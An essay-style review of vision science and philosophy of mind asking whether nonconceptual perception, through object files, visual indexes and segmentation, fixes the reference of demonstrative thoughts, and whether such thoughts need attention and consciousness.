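Search times fit this account. People find a single red letter among green ones almost at once, however many green ones there are. But finding a green T among green Xs and brown Ts takes longer with every letter added, as we would expect if people have to attend to locations in turn to find out which colour goes with which shape.

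Location can explain how red and square come together in one representation, but not why we see a square as the same one after it moves. In 1992 Daniel Kahneman, Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed that the visual system opens an object file, a temporary representation that stays with one object and collects information about it. When the scene changes, the system first determines whether each object now in view continues an earlier one. If so, it retrieves the contents of the earlier object's file, then combines them with the new information so that we see a single thing moving or changing.

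The main evidence for object files is the preview effect. Viewers see letters appear inside boxes. The letters vanish, the boxes move, and a letter appears in one of them for the viewer to name. People name it faster if it was in that box before than if it was in another one. The design rules out the letter's position as an explanation, so the information about the letter must have travelled with the box. *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge* (Scholl, 2024) cites later work with the same method in which some object files lasted for at least eight seconds.

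The visual system can treat an object as the continuation of an earlier one because its path is continuous, even if its appearance changes completely. Burke described an example, the tunnel effect, in 1952. If a yellow ball passes behind a screen and a red cup comes out on the other side when the ball should have reappeared, people see one thing that changed while it was hidden. Murez and Recanati (2016) note in *Mental Files* that people still see it this way even if they judge that there were two objects.

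### Visual indexes

An object file contains information about an object, but its contents do not explain how it came to be the file of that object and not of a lookalike. Pylyshyn's theory of visual indexes is an attempt to fill this gap. He called the indexes FINSTs, short for "instantiation fingers", because each works like a finger resting on a thing. The process has several steps:

1. Something conspicuous in the scene, such as a sudden flash, captures one of a small number of indexes.
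2. The index stays attached to that thing as it moves.
3. The index allows the visual system to open an object file for the thing.
4. Other processes can then use the index to reach the thing and find out its colour, shape or kind.

Pylyshyn and Storm compare an index to a pointer in a computer program, which gives the address of some data but does not contain the data. Certain features cause an object to capture an index, but on Pylyshyn's account the resulting file need not record those features. Similarly, pressing a doorbell causes a ring that carries no description of the visitor.

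Scholl and Pylyshyn (1999), in *Tracking Items Through Occlusion*, give a reason to think that vision needs several indexes at once. To see that a dot is inside a ring, or that three dots lie in a line, the visual system has to refer to all the items together, so it must pick them out before it can register how they are arranged.

Object files and indexes are easy to combine, since an index can determine which object a file is about. In Treisman and Gelade's feature integration theory, attention goes to a place, and the features found there become an object. Pylyshyn's index theory instead holds that the visual system first marks several objects, wherever they are, and attention can then go to any of them.

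### Pointing with the eyes

A person can also keep track of an object by looking at it. Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997), in *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, argue that eye fixations serve as pointers ("deictic" comes from the Greek for pointing). They sort mental processes by how long they take: about a millisecond for a neuron's signal, 50 milliseconds for noticing a stimulus, a third of a second for an eye movement, and two or three seconds for dialling a phone number. At the scale of a third of a second, they think, body movements connect perception to the plans a person is carrying out. While someone looks at a cup, she can apply her plan to whatever is at the point of fixation, without storing a description of the cup or its coordinates.

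Ballard and colleagues illustrate this with a video game in which bees chase a penguin. The program stores an address under the name "the-bee-chasing-me", which leads to the nearest bee's weight, speed and number of stripes. When another bee takes the lead, the program changes the address instead of copying all of the new bee's properties. An eye movement does the same job, but it points to something in the world rather than in a computer's memory. The theory also explains a result from Kowler and Anton's reading experiment. People normally look once at each word, but when the letters were reversed they looked at every letter. They could see the whole word clearly from one position, so the extra fixations cannot have been for sharper vision.

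Fixations differ from visual indexes in two ways. The eyes can point at only one thing at a time, so anything else the task involves has to go into working memory, whereas Pylyshyn and Storm's students tracked several crosses without moving their eyes. The eyes also often find their target by its features. Ballard and colleagues describe a simulated robot that learned to pick up a green block with another block on top of it. The robot first looks at something green, then looks at the top of the stack, moves the upper block to the table, and looks for green again. This is a good model of how a pointer can replace a description once it is in place, but it doesn't support the idea that the pointer gets there without using features.

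### Attention and the division of the scene

Philosophers who want perception to connect thought with objects before any concept is applied have taken three claims from this research: that the process precedes attention, that it uses no stored knowledge, and that it relies mainly on space and time instead of features. Not all of these philosophers need all three claims. Pylyshyn's indexes have to precede attention, because they are supposed to provide the targets to which attention can move. Raftopoulos and Müller, however, allow attention itself to single out the object, provided that no concept directs it.

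When it comes to tracking, the claim about attention is the weakest. Pylyshyn and Storm call indexing preattentive, but they allow that people may decide which of the indexed objects to go on tracking. In *How many objects can you track?*, Alvarez and Franconeri (2007) found that people could track up to eight objects that moved slowly enough, but only one that moved very fast. A fixed set of four or five indexes does not predict this. Alvarez and Franconeri conclude that tracking is a form of attention that draws on a limited resource, which people can divide among many slow objects or concentrate on one fast one. Another proposal is that the visual system can track any number of objects in parallel and loses them only when they pass too close together. Both alternatives keep parallel tracking without needing a fixed number of indexes.

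Tracking also affects what people notice about objects. Quilty-Dunn and Green, in *Perceptual Attribution and Perceptual Reference*, cite a finding by Bahrami that people detect changes in colour and shape better in items they are tracking than in other items, as one would expect if tracked items receive attention. Still, a person can track an object while knowing very little about it. The review article *Multiple object tracking* describes how movement disrupts people's awareness of the colours and shapes of the objects they are following.

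The case for a preattentive stage is stronger for segmentation, the division of the scene into candidate objects, than for tracking. If attention can go to an object and not just to a place, something must already have marked that object off from its surroundings. In a 1994 experiment, Robert Egly, Jon Driver and Robert Rafal drew viewers' attention to one end of a rectangle. The viewers then responded faster to a target at the other end of the same rectangle than to one equally far away on a neighbouring rectangle. In 1997 Cathleen Moore and Howard Egeth asked people to compare the lengths of two lines on a background of dots. On some trials the dots formed a pattern that makes one line look longer than another of the same length. People's judgements showed the illusion even though they could not report the pattern. The simpler explanation is that vision grouped the dots without attention,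 though people may have noticed the pattern and instantly forgotten it. Neither experiment shows that vision can follow an object without attention.

### Ducks, balls and screens

The tunnel effect shows that adults' vision can give a continuous path more weight than a change of appearance. Infants seem to do this even when an adult would conclude at once that there are two objects. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, relied on infants' tendency to look longer at things they do not expect. In one experiment, ten-month-olds saw a toy come out from the far side of one screen and go back, and then an identical toy do the same at a second screen. Nothing crossed the gap between the screens. When the experimenter removed the screens, the infants looked at a single toy for 9.3 seconds on average and at two toys for 7.5 seconds. They had not looked longer at the single toy in trials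 without these movements, so the empty gap had apparently led them to expect two toys.

Xu and Carey then used one wide screen and two very different toys, such as a yellow duck that appeared on one side and a white ball that appeared on the other. This time the ten-month-olds looked at a single toy for 7.3 seconds and at two for 10.3. Infants who had not seen the toys come and go showed the same preference for two, so the difference between a duck and a ball had apparently not affected what the infants expected. If they first saw both toys together for a few seconds, the preference disappeared. In a further experiment, infants soon lost interest in a duck that kept reappearing but not in a duck that alternated with a ball, so they had noticed how the toys differed. By twelve months, infants could use the difference. Twelve of sixteen preferred two toys at the start, but only four did after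 watching the toys emerge.

Xu and Carey themselves suggested that ten-month-olds have a general sortal concept, *bounded physical object*, which lets them count objects and trace them through space and time, but do not yet have sortals such as *duck* and *ball*. Five years later, Carey and Xu (2001) argued in *Infants' knowledge of objects* that young infants' representations of objects are the same as the object files of adult vision. Defenders of nonconceptual perception usually cite the later interpretation, but the looking times are compatible with both.

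Other psychologists questioned whether ten-month-olds fail to use features. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, pointed out that the infants had to compare two events, one with a screen and one without, and might do better if they only had to follow one. Lin, Stavans and colleagues (2024), in *Infants Can Use Temporary or Scant Categorical Information to Individuate Objects*, review 25 years of evidence that they do better. In one experiment, a transparent panel stood behind the screen, so that whatever was there remained behind something when the screen came down. Infants of nine and a half months then looked longer if they saw only a ball where there should have been a ball and a block. Brain recordings suggest that infants of five to seven months use shape in this way while the screen is still up. Leslie and Kaldy (2001), in *Indexing Individual Objects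 in Infant Working Memory*, discuss evidence of individuation by features at four and a half months.

Lin and colleagues also correct a common description of the original result, given by Murez and Recanati, for example, that ten-month-olds expect one object behind the screen. The infants seem to have had no expectation about what was there, which is different from judging that the duck and the ball were the same thing. When twelve-month-olds saw two cups that differed only in pattern appear in turn, they were no more surprised to find no cup than to find one. Nine-month-olds who had seen a toy wolf and a ball come out of a box in turn and go back in showed no surprise when someone shook the box and it made no noise.

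Infants avoid this failure if they can put the two objects into different categories. At nine or ten months they succeed with a doll and a toy dog, or with a ball that moves by itself and one that a hand carries. Lin and colleagues asked whether the categories have to be lasting kinds. They tested 96 fourteen-month-olds with two objects that differed only in their features, and the infants succeeded if they had earlier seen one object supporting the other. They also tested 96 nine-month-olds, who succeeded with a block and a cylinder after seeing each among objects of a similar shape. Lin and colleagues conclude that a category serves as a tag, which allows the system that keeps object files to pass information to a separate system for physical reasoning. Kibbe and Leslie (2019) found that young infants could remember a hidden object's category after forgetting its perceptual features. So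 the files of hidden objects may contain categories from early on, although a category such as "the one that was underneath" is much simpler than the concept of a duck.

### When features matter

Most of these experiments test how the visual system keeps track of an object, not how it first picks one out. Quilty-Dunn and Green call these processes reference maintenance and reference locking, and point out that they may follow different rules. For example, vision may need a visible boundary to pick out an object but still keep track of it after it goes behind a wall. So evidence that place and path matter most for maintenance does not show that they matter most for locking. A grey object on a grey table would be hard to pick out if it did not differ from the table in brightness, texture or movement.

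Adults also use features to keep track of objects. Andrew Hollingworth and colleagues asked people to look towards one of several coloured discs arranged in a ring. While the eyes were moving, the ring sometimes turned slightly, so the eyes landed between two discs. People then quickly looked to the disc of the colour they had been aiming for. Its position no longer distinguished it from its neighbour, so their visual systems must have used its colour. Quilty-Dunn and Green take such findings to show that the visual system uses different features to maintain reference in different situations, rather than using none, all of them, or one privileged set. Their proposal fits the evidence better than a strict rule that space and time come first, and it can still explain the tunnel effect, where an object's path is a very good guide to which object is which.

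Tracking an object depends on whether it holds together, as well as on where it is and when. Scholl says that adults and infants both have trouble tracking things that do not move as connected wholes. Adults track solid objects better than things that seem to pour from place to place like a liquid, and they find it harder to maintain an object file when one object splits in two. After that result, Scholl and others showed infants a cracker that broke into two pieces, and the infants lost track of how much cracker there was.

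### Built-in assumptions and learned knowledge

This preference for connected, continuously moving things means that the visual system depends on assumptions about the world. Raftopoulos and Müller accept this, but hold that the perceiver need not know or believe that objects move on continuous paths. They require this stage of vision to be cognitively impenetrable, meaning that the perceiver's beliefs cannot affect it, and these built-in assumptions are compatible with that. The tunnel effect supports their view, because people who know that a ball cannot turn into a cup still see it happen.

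The evidence on segmentation is less favourable. When two regions share a border, the visual system has to treat one as an object and the other as background. In experiments that began in the early 1990s, Mary Peterson and colleagues found that people were more likely to see a region as the object if it had the outline of something familiar, such as a standing woman, and that the effect was weaker when the picture was upside down. Memory for shapes therefore seems to affect which region people see as the object. But telling people what an upside-down region depicted did not have the same effect, which suggests that the visual system draws on its own memories of shapes rather than on general knowledge. If so, segmentation uses stored knowledge, contrary to the strongest version of the claim, but may not use the viewer's concepts.

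Language presents a harder problem. Nine-month-olds who normally fail the duck-and-ball test pass it if an adult says "a duck!" and "a ball!" as the toys appear. Scholl, who thinks that infants' knowledge of objects may simply be the working of their visual systems, admits that this is difficult to explain if those systems are largely closed to language. The words might affect how infants remember the toys while the toys are hidden, rather than how infants see them. If so, the finding would not apply to someone who keeps an unfamiliar object in full view, but nobody has yet shown that this is what happens.

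## The argument that nonconceptual perception fixes demonstrative reference

Suppose that the woman's visual system has singled out the grey thing on the kitchen table and is keeping track of it, all without using any concept she has. It is a further claim that this makes her thought "that is moving" a thought about the grey thing. Raftopoulos and Müller made this claim in a short paper in 2002 and defended it at greater length in 2006. Their argument has five steps:

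1. Descriptions cannot fix all reference, because each description depends on the reference of further terms or concepts.
2. Perceptual demonstratives are the most basic case in which something other than a description fixes reference.
3. Early vision individuates objects, by opening object files for them, before the perceiver applies any concept.
4. Individuating an object is enough to fix the reference of a perceptual demonstrative.
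5. So perception fixes the reference of perceptual demonstratives without concepts.

Philosophical arguments support the claims about descriptions and demonstratives, and vision science supports the claim about individuation. The fourth step, which links the philosophical claims to the scientific one, has the least support. Raftopoulos and Müller (2006) say their case rests on evidence that object files need not involve concepts, and on the requirement that reference to particular things begin at a nonconceptual level. Even if both are right, it does not follow that opening an object file is enough for reference.

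### A causal mode of presentation

Philosophers have usually understood Frege's modes of presentation as descriptions. Raftopoulos and Müller adapt a theory by Manuel García-Carpintero to keep modes of presentation without treating them as descriptions.

García-Carpintero's *A presuppositional account of reference fixing* (2000) defends a form of direct reference on which a speaker presupposes, rather than asserts, the conditions that fix a word's reference. As Raftopoulos and Müller explain the theory, a speaker who points at a house and says "that is beautiful" takes it for granted that one object is the most salient when she says "that", and that her word refers to it. She can do this because she has a dossier on the house, which includes where it is and how it looks. García-Carpintero (2025), in *Coordination*, still gives an account of this kind, starting from Frege's problem of how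 a true identity statement can be informative.

Raftopoulos and Müller replace the presupposition with the nonconceptual content of the speaker's perception, because taking a proposition for granted requires having the concepts in it. They also replace the dossier, which could contain anything she associates with the house, with an object file that contains only what vision can extract from the scene without drawing on her knowledge or beliefs. In their 2002 account, the file at first held only information about the object's place and path. By 2006 it could also hold the object's colour, shape, size and orientation.

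They call this mode of presentation causal, not descriptive, because the information comes directly from the object, with no concept in between. They compare this with Michael Devitt's view that a demonstrative's sense lies in the causal chain that connects it with its object. The chain starts when someone perceives the object, which Devitt calls a grounding.

Raftopoulos and Müller test their theory on a case from Loar's *The semantics of singular terms* (1976). Smith and Jones see the same man on the train every morning. One evening they are talking about him in front of the television, unaware that he is the man being interviewed. Smith turns to the interview and says, "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, but Jones thinks Smith still means the man on the train. Jones has the right man in mind, and his belief is true in the same circumstances as Smith's, yet he has misunderstood.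 Smith may also have just learned the man's job from the interview, whereas Jones has no reason to connect the job with the man on the train.

According to Raftopoulos and Müller, Jones has two object files for one man, so information in one does not reach the other. If Jones had followed the man from the train to the studio, he would have had a single file and known that this was the same person. This is plausible if "file" means any store of information about a person. But Jones's file on the man from the train has lasted at least since the morning, while the object files of vision science last for seconds. Echeverri distinguishes object files from recognitional files, which may contain long-term memories of someone's face, age and name. Jones's file on the man from the train is a recognitional file, and early vision alone cannot explain it. The case shows that modes of presentation matter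 for understanding and for justified belief, but not that they determine reference, since Smith and Jones think of the same man.

A case within a single glance would suit the theory better. Suppose a long loaf hides the middle of the grey thing on the kitchen table, so the woman sees what look like two grey things, one at each end of the loaf. Her visual system has opened two files, and she would learn something from the thought "that is the same thing as that".

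Raftopoulos and Müller also discuss an example from Peacocke. A woman looks at a column and a window of equal length, and the two lengths look the same to her. She can still reasonably wonder whether they *are* the same, and would learn something if she were told so. By Frege's test, she must be thinking of the length in two different ways. As Raftopoulos and Müller report it, Peacocke concluded that differences in mode of presentation do not distinguish the contents of experience that demonstratives pick out. They reply that he left out location, and that the modes of presentation differ because the woman sees one length here and the other there.

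This reply explains why she can wonder about the lengths, but it fits badly with the rest of their theory. They say that the visual system indexes an object as an individual, not as something at a certain place. If place is part of the mode of presentation, a cup sliding across a table has a new mode of presentation at every moment, yet someone watching it learns nothing from being told it is still the same cup.

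The difficulty is that Raftopoulos and Müller identify the mode of presentation with several different things. In 2002 it is the object file, and in 2006 it is usually the information in the file, but in one passage it is the causal chain from the object to the demonstrative. The file explains Smith and Jones, and why the sliding cup stays the same cup for the person watching. The information explains the column and the window. The causal chain is the best candidate for what connects a thought to its object, but it isn't how the object appears to anyone. Frege expected the mode of presentation to do all of this, and Raftopoulos and Müller have not shown that any single thing can.

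### From attention to segmentation

The two papers also differ on what connects the file to the object. In 2002 Raftopoulos and Müller say attention does, whether directed at a place or at an object. They draw on the theory that eye fixations work as pointers, and say that while someone's eyes rest on part of a scene, her brain's representation refers to that part. By 2006 they think attention brings memory and concepts into perception, so they say the connection is made by the processes that segment a scene into objects before attention takes effect.

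The change protects the claim that no concept is involved, but it doesn't explain how the woman's "that" refers to only one object. Segmentation marks off many things at once, such as the table, a spoon, a kettle and the grey thing. Attention could select one of them in the 2002 version, but in the 2006 version nothing that happens before attention does so. The mental act that Raftopoulos and Müller set out to explain begins when an object draws someone's attention, and in places they still write that attention supplies the causal chains or divides the scene into objects. A better version of the theory would combine the two papers, so that segmentation supplies the candidates and attention selects one. That version would work only if attention can select an object without concepts, which they deny in 2006.

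### Why some reference must do without descriptions

Devitt (2021), in *The irrelevance of intentions to refer*, calls description theories "essentially incomplete" because of a regress like the one that threatens concepts. This is a good argument for the first step, but it does not show which words refer without a description. Words for colours and shapes might be connected to the world causally, and "that" might be short for a description made up of those words. Devitt fills the gap by arguing that some thoughts are plausibly about particular objects through a direct relation, that languages surely have conventional ways of expressing such thoughts, and that demonstratives are the most likely candidates. This alone will not persuade someone who doubts that such thoughts exist, but the case of the onlooker who takes Superman for a bird and then a plane is an independent reason to accept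 them.

Devitt has another argument, which does address demonstratives. Suppose a descriptivist proposes that "that" means "the thing I am now perceiving". The description fits the grey thing only because the woman perceives it. But her perceiving it is already enough to connect her thought with it, so describing that relation adds nothing.

Devitt makes a similar objection to theories on which a speaker's intentions fix reference. An intention to refer to something is a thought about referring, so it requires the concept of reference. Three-year-olds refer to things but probably lack that concept. This is a problem for Siegel's account, which explains basic demonstrative reference by an intention that perception anchors. On Devitt's own view, a demonstrative refers to the object the speaker has in mind, through a causal link that arises when the object is, or was, the focus of her perception.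 In Reimer's example, where a woman sees her own keys but grabs her colleague's, Devitt holds that "these" refers to her own keys and that her grab is a separate, failed attempt to refer.

Devitt also accepts that perception can connect one word with two things. Someone looks at a treetop while touching what he wrongly takes to be the trunk of the same tree, and says, "This is a tree with such a nice trunk." Devitt concludes that "this" partially refers to each tree but determinately refers to neither.

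Raftopoulos and Müller add an argument from action, which they take from Pylyshyn. Someone who reaches for a cup reaches for a particular cup. Pylyshyn argues that a purely descriptive system could not explain this, because it could represent that *something* has certain properties but not that *this very thing* has them. He adds that such a system could not tell that two of its descriptions were of the same object. The second point is stronger than the first, because an action can reach a particular thing without being guided by a representation of that thing. A mousetrap catches a particular mouse, though it would have caught any mouse that stepped on it, and nothing in the trap represents the mouse it caught. But a creature that has to recognise that the cup it is touching is the one it saw a moment ago needs some way of keeping track of the cup itself.

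### Is it a description under another name?

Raftopoulos and Müller concede that the contents of an object file, put into words, would be "object in such and such a location with such and such visual features". This looks very much like the kind of description they want to avoid. They reply, following John Campbell, that such a description helps to determine which object the demonstrative refers to but is not part of what the speaker says. That would satisfy Kaplan, who held the same about the rule for "I". But their opponent asks how the reference gets fixed, and a description can fix it without being part of the content.

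Their other reply is that the file does not use concepts. This helps only if a description has to be conceptual. Echeverri defines descriptivism by two claims:

- referring to an object requires first representing its properties;
- the object referred to is the one and only thing that has those properties.

Neither claim is about concepts. A nonconceptual content, much like a photograph, might refer to whatever matches it. So the file's content could be nonconceptual and still fix reference the way a description does.

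Suppose a woman seems to see a white cup straight ahead of her. She is really looking into a mirror, which shows a cup off to her left, and an identical cup happens to stand behind the mirror exactly where she seems to see one. The hidden cup fits the content of her experience perfectly, since it has the right look and is in the right place, while the cup on her left has the right look but is in the wrong place. Even so, if she thinks "that is chipped", her thought is about the cup she sees in the mirror, since she has never seen the hidden one.

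Cases like this strongly suggest that an object does not become the referent by fitting the information in the file. Raftopoulos and Müller have good reason to agree, because their theory is meant to explain how someone under an illusion can refer to a thing while misperceiving it. On that reading, "causal and not descriptive" is accurate. Information about place and colour helps the visual system open a file for one thing, just as a noise can draw someone's attention to a door without describing it. But then the causal route fixes the reference, not the way the object looks, which weakens their claim that the mode of presentation plays a decisive part. Devitt's objection to redundant descriptions would also apply to the mode of presentation, unless that mode has some other role, such as explaining why an identity can be informative.

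### Does opening a file refer to anything?

Raftopoulos and Müller describe what individuation achieves in different ways. They usually say that it "allows" reference to an object, as if it were preparation for a later act. Elsewhere in the 2006 paper, they say that singling out an object without concepts is itself "intentional, since it refers to an object".

The weaker claim, that individuation only makes reference possible, is easier to believe, but it does not support their conclusion. Something further must happen before the woman thinks about the grey thing, and concepts might be involved in that. The stronger claim would support the conclusion, but it implies that the visual system refers to everything it has a file for. Someone tracking four crosses would be referring to all four, even if she was thinking about only one of them or about none. That may be acceptable if "refers" describes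 a state of her visual system, but it would then still be unclear how the system's reference becomes hers.

An object file can also open when there is no suitable object. Echeverri imagines an observer who sees a distant, dense swarm of bees approaching and takes it for a single moving body. He argues that an object file becomes active but fails to refer, because it is supposed to represent one object and there are many. This is open to question, because an observer who thinks "that is getting closer" seems to have a true thought about the swarm, even though she is wrong about what sort of thing it is.

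Apparent motion is a clearer case. When a display shows a shape in one place and then another shape nearby, people see one thing that moves and perhaps changes shape. Quilty-Dunn and Green cite a 2012 experiment in which Darko Odic and colleagues found that the preview effect follows this illusory path. The visual system kept a single object file even though no object had moved between the two places.

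This conflicts with Raftopoulos and Müller's claim that there can be no individuation without an object to supply the information. They could reply that a file individuates something only if that thing exists. That would save the fourth step of the argument but weaken the third. Experiments show that files open and persist, but cannot by themselves establish that each file belongs to a real object, because that also depends on how the file is related to the world.

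### Bare pointers and "that F"

If information in the file does not pick out an object by describing it, the visual system might be able to refer to the object without representing any of its properties. Pylyshyn thinks it can. As Quilty-Dunn and Green present his view, a visual index is like a bare "that". Raftopoulos and Müller agree that the first representation of an object is of something almost featureless, but unlike Pylyshyn, they give the demonstrative a mode of presentation.

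Pylyshyn relied largely on evidence that people can keep tracking objects without noticing that their colours or shapes have changed. But one of his experiments suggests that location is an exception. In 2006 Brian Keane and Pylyshyn made objects disappear briefly while people were tracking them. People tracked the objects better when they reappeared where they had vanished than when they reappeared anywhere else, even where their movement should have taken them. The visual system had apparently recorded where each object was last seen and used that record to find it again.

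Burge has moved in the opposite direction since his early work on de re belief. In writings from 2009 and 2010, he holds that perception always refers by way of an attributed property, so its content has the form "that F", as in "that grey body". The attribution guides the reference but need not be correct. A person can see a green cup as blue and still refer to it. But Burge thinks that to refer to a body, the visual system must get at least something about its general shape right, for example that it has a boundary or holds together.

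Burge uses this structure to distinguish perception from thought. In the thought "that cup is chipped", "cup" helps pick out the object, while "chipped" only says something about it. He thinks perception has no equivalent of "is chipped", because every property it attributes serves to guide reference. Perception therefore never has the structure of a complete thought.

Quilty-Dunn and Green's flexible model, on which the visual system uses different properties to keep track of objects in different situations, conflicts both with this claim and with Pylyshyn's bare pointers. The choice depends on which properties are reliable or prominent at the time, as three results show:

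- In 2014 Frank Papenmeier and colleagues interrupted a tracking task by rotating the display, zooming it, or making the objects jump. People did better if the targets kept their distinctive colours through the interruption. If two objects swapped colours while moving smoothly, it made no difference.
- In a 2020 study by H. Jiang, a sudden change of colour in full view reduced the preview effect. A change behind a screen did not: the effect was 57 milliseconds with a change and 55 without.
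- In 2008 Robert Gordon and colleagues had people name a picture, such as a fish, after moving their eyes towards it. If the fish turned round during the eye movement, the preview effect was smaller for pictures near the centre of vision, but not for those further out. People could still often tell that a distant fish had turned, so they had represented its direction without using it to keep track of the fish.

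Burge might reply that properties the visual system does not use to track an object could still have helped it pick the object out initially. Quilty-Dunn and Green answer with an object that turns from red to blue while the visual system is tracking it without using colour. Perception now attributes blue to the object. But blue cannot have helped to pick the object out, because the object was red then, and blue does not help to track it now.

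Another possible reply is that the function of every such attribution is to guide reference, even if some never do, just as the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though most never do. Quilty-Dunn and Green respond that sperm are useful only when they fertilise an egg, whereas seeing that an apple is red can help someone judge whether it is ripe, even if she singled it out by its shape. This is a good answer to the claim that *every* attribution guides reference. As they acknowledge, it does not refute the weaker claim that every perceptual reference needs *some* attribution to guide it. It also does not show that perception has the structure of a complete thought, and they do not say that it does.

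The flexible model is compatible with much of what Raftopoulos and Müller say, since by 2006 they allow vision to use colour and shape when place and movement are not enough. An experiment by Ashleigh Richard and colleagues fits their view less well. The researchers gave people a cue telling them which object to look at, by its colour or by its position. On some trials the objects moved and swapped colours while people's eyes were moving. People given a colour cue often looked next at whichever object now had that colour, even when told to go by position and ignore colour. After a position cue, colour had no effect. So what people held in working memory changed how their visual systems matched objects across the eye movement, which is hard to reconcile with a process driven entirely by the scene. But the process was not simply under their control either, since telling them to ignore colour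 did not remove its influence. The experiment also concerns how the visual system keeps track of an object, and the system may pick objects out differently.

### Echeverri's third way

Echeverri thinks the debate has overlooked a possibility. Singularists such as Campbell reject descriptivism and hold that a causal relation to the object fixes reference, with representation coming later. Echeverri agrees with the descriptivists that representation comes first, but denies that this representation is of the object's properties. The visual system starts with smaller elements, such as dots, edges and patches of surface, and represents some of them as belonging together in one solid thing.

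One of his examples is a test for colour blindness, in which people with normal colour vision see a green "5" among dots of other colours. To see it, they must be sensitive to the fact that certain dots are close together and similar in hue. Those are relations between the dots, and the "5" itself is not close together or similar in hue. So the visual system does not find the "5" by searching for the one object with those properties. Until it has grouped the dots, there is no candidate that could have them. Echeverri writes the content that fixes the reference of a demonstrative file, THIS, as a function of a sequence of elements:

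- content of THIS = *f*(*E*₁, *E*₂, …, *E*ₙ)

The function stands for the principles by which vision groups elements and separates a figure from its background. The file refers to an object only if elements in the world match the represented sequence and are causally related to it in the appropriate way. The file can therefore still refer to a straight stick that looks bent in water, because the visual system attributes bentness to the stick after grouping has singled it out. Echeverri argues, against Burge, that nothing the file attributes to the object has to be true of it.

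A descriptivist could object that this still relies on a description, "the elements that belong to the same object". Echeverri replies that the visual system cannot start by representing that relation, since it would first have to determine what counts as one object. This is the best available answer to the worry that nonconceptual content is really descriptive, and Raftopoulos and Müller could adopt it. But they would have to give up the claim that the object file is the mind's first contact with the world, because grouping has to represent its elements before any object file opens.

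It also moves the regress to a lower level. If the visual system represents edges and dots, something must connect those representations to the edges and dots in front of the perceiver. Echeverri admits he has no final solution, but thinks it is progress to explain a complex ability by simpler ones. He expects the explanation to end in a purely causal process, with steps so simple that a machine could carry them out. He leaves open whether the last of those steps would still represent anything.

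## Whether demonstrative thought requires attention and consciousness

So far, the explanation of the woman's thought has not depended on her being conscious of anything. Her visual system could group edges into a grey thing, open an object file for it and follow it across the table without giving her any experience. But she consciously sees the grey thing, and she is attending to it rather than to anything else on the table. If she could not think "that is moving" without experience or attention, segmentation and object files are only part of the explanation.

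The philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "conscious". A perceptual state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to see grey. It is access conscious if the person can use its information, unprompted, in reasoning, speech and action. The two normally occur together. In blindsight, which follows damage to the primary visual cortex, a person responds to things in part of the visual field but denies seeing them. Smithies (2011), in *What Is the Role of Consciousness in Demonstrative Thought?*, describes a typical test in which an experimenter shows a patient an X or an O in the blind area and insists on a guess. The patient is usually right. One patient, DB, was surprised by his results and said several times that he had only been guessing. Patients like him don't volunteer anything about what is in the blind area,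 so they seem to lack access consciousness of it as well as phenomenal consciousness.

### Campbell's theory

Campbell (2002) argues in *Reference and Consciousness* that we can think about the objects we see because we can consciously attend to them. In his example, you are at a crowded dinner table, and your neighbour says something about "that woman". You can see all the guests, but you do not know whom your neighbour means until you visually pick the woman out from the sea of faces. Campbell then supposes that you have some of the abilities of a blindsight patient, so you can reliably guess what the woman is eating and wearing and point to her correctly, but your experience is still a sea of faces. He thinks that, in an ordinary sense, you still do not know who she is.

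His main argument for giving consciousness this role has two premises:

1. Knowing what a demonstrative refers to is what causes and justifies a person's ways of checking claims that contain it and of working out what follows from them.
2. Conscious attention to the object is what causes and justifies those ways of checking and working things out.
3. So conscious attention to the object provides knowledge of what the demonstrative refers to.

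To check whether "that is moving" is true, the woman in the kitchen has to watch the grey thing and not the spoon. To catch it, she has to reach for it. According to Campbell, her conscious attention to the grey thing makes it the target of her looking and reaching. He says her attention also justifies these actions, because it is how she knows which thing her thought is about.

Campbell uses vision science to support the second premise. Suppose someone has to say whether a dot lies inside a winding loop. Shimon Ullman proposed that the visual system spreads a kind of colouring outwards from the dot until it meets a boundary. If the spreading stops, the dot is inside. The person is not conscious of this process, but it needs a starting point, and Campbell thinks conscious attention to the dot provides one.

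Something unconscious could presumably provide a starting point too, as it must when a blindsight patient reaches accurately for an object. Campbell answers that the patient does not understand why the reach succeeds, and registers only that something there can be grasped, not the object whose properties make it graspable. Campbell says we would still call this guessing, however fast and reliable such patients became. He thinks only conscious experience presents us with objects themselves, not just what we can do with them.

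Smithies also believes that demonstrative thought requires consciousness, but doubts that Campbell has explained why. If Pylyshyn's visual indexes exist, or even could exist, an unconscious perceptual process can connect someone with an object. Campbell's theory also doesn't explain the dinner-table case. Your experience includes the woman, and your visual system has selected her as the target of your guesses. Both things Campbell requires are present, though separately, and you still do not know whom your neighbour means.

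The example has two other weaknesses. First, it concerns someone else's use of "that", and you could fail to understand your neighbour while having demonstrative thoughts of your own. Second, you are only guessing about the woman, so you may lack access consciousness of her as well as the right kind of experience, and either lack might explain why you don't seem to know who she is. Sean Kelly has objected that someone who could locate her, follow her movements and report on her would know, in an ordinary sense, which woman it was.

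### Whether attention brings concepts with it

Raftopoulos and Müller agree with Campbell that information about place and movement helps fix what a demonstrative refers to, and that this does not require a sortal. But they think attention brings concepts into perception, so they object that Campbell explains thought by an experience that is already conceptual, which restarts the regress.

Raftopoulos and Müller also accuse Campbell of inconsistency. In one of his examples, archaeologists dig up an artefact that they can refer to but cannot classify, and Campbell concludes that reference is more basic than sortals. Raftopoulos and Müller reply that the archaeologists may be applying concepts of its shape, colour and texture, and that Campbell says elsewhere that demonstrative reference involves a high-level identification of the object.

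Raftopoulos (2009), in *Reference, perception, and attention*, develops the objection. He accepts that reference depends on a "binding parameter", whatever the visual system uses to assign several features to one object, but denies that this requires attention to objects. He argues that if it did, fixing the reference would involve sortals after all, because attention to objects allows a person's knowledge to influence her vision. His evidence comes partly from the timing of attention. Nogueira de Carvalho explains that Raftopoulos relies on brain recordings discussed by Victor Lamme, in which attention first has an effect about 200 milliseconds after something appears. By then the visual system is already exchanging signals with higher centres, and Raftopoulos counts only the first 150 milliseconds or so as early vision.

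Raftopoulos also discusses Mohan Matthen's view that only the dorsal stream, the visual pathway that guides action, establishes reference to objects. Raftopoulos agrees that the dorsal stream can do this, which would mean that reference does not need conscious attention. But he thinks the ventral stream, which serves recognition, can do it too.

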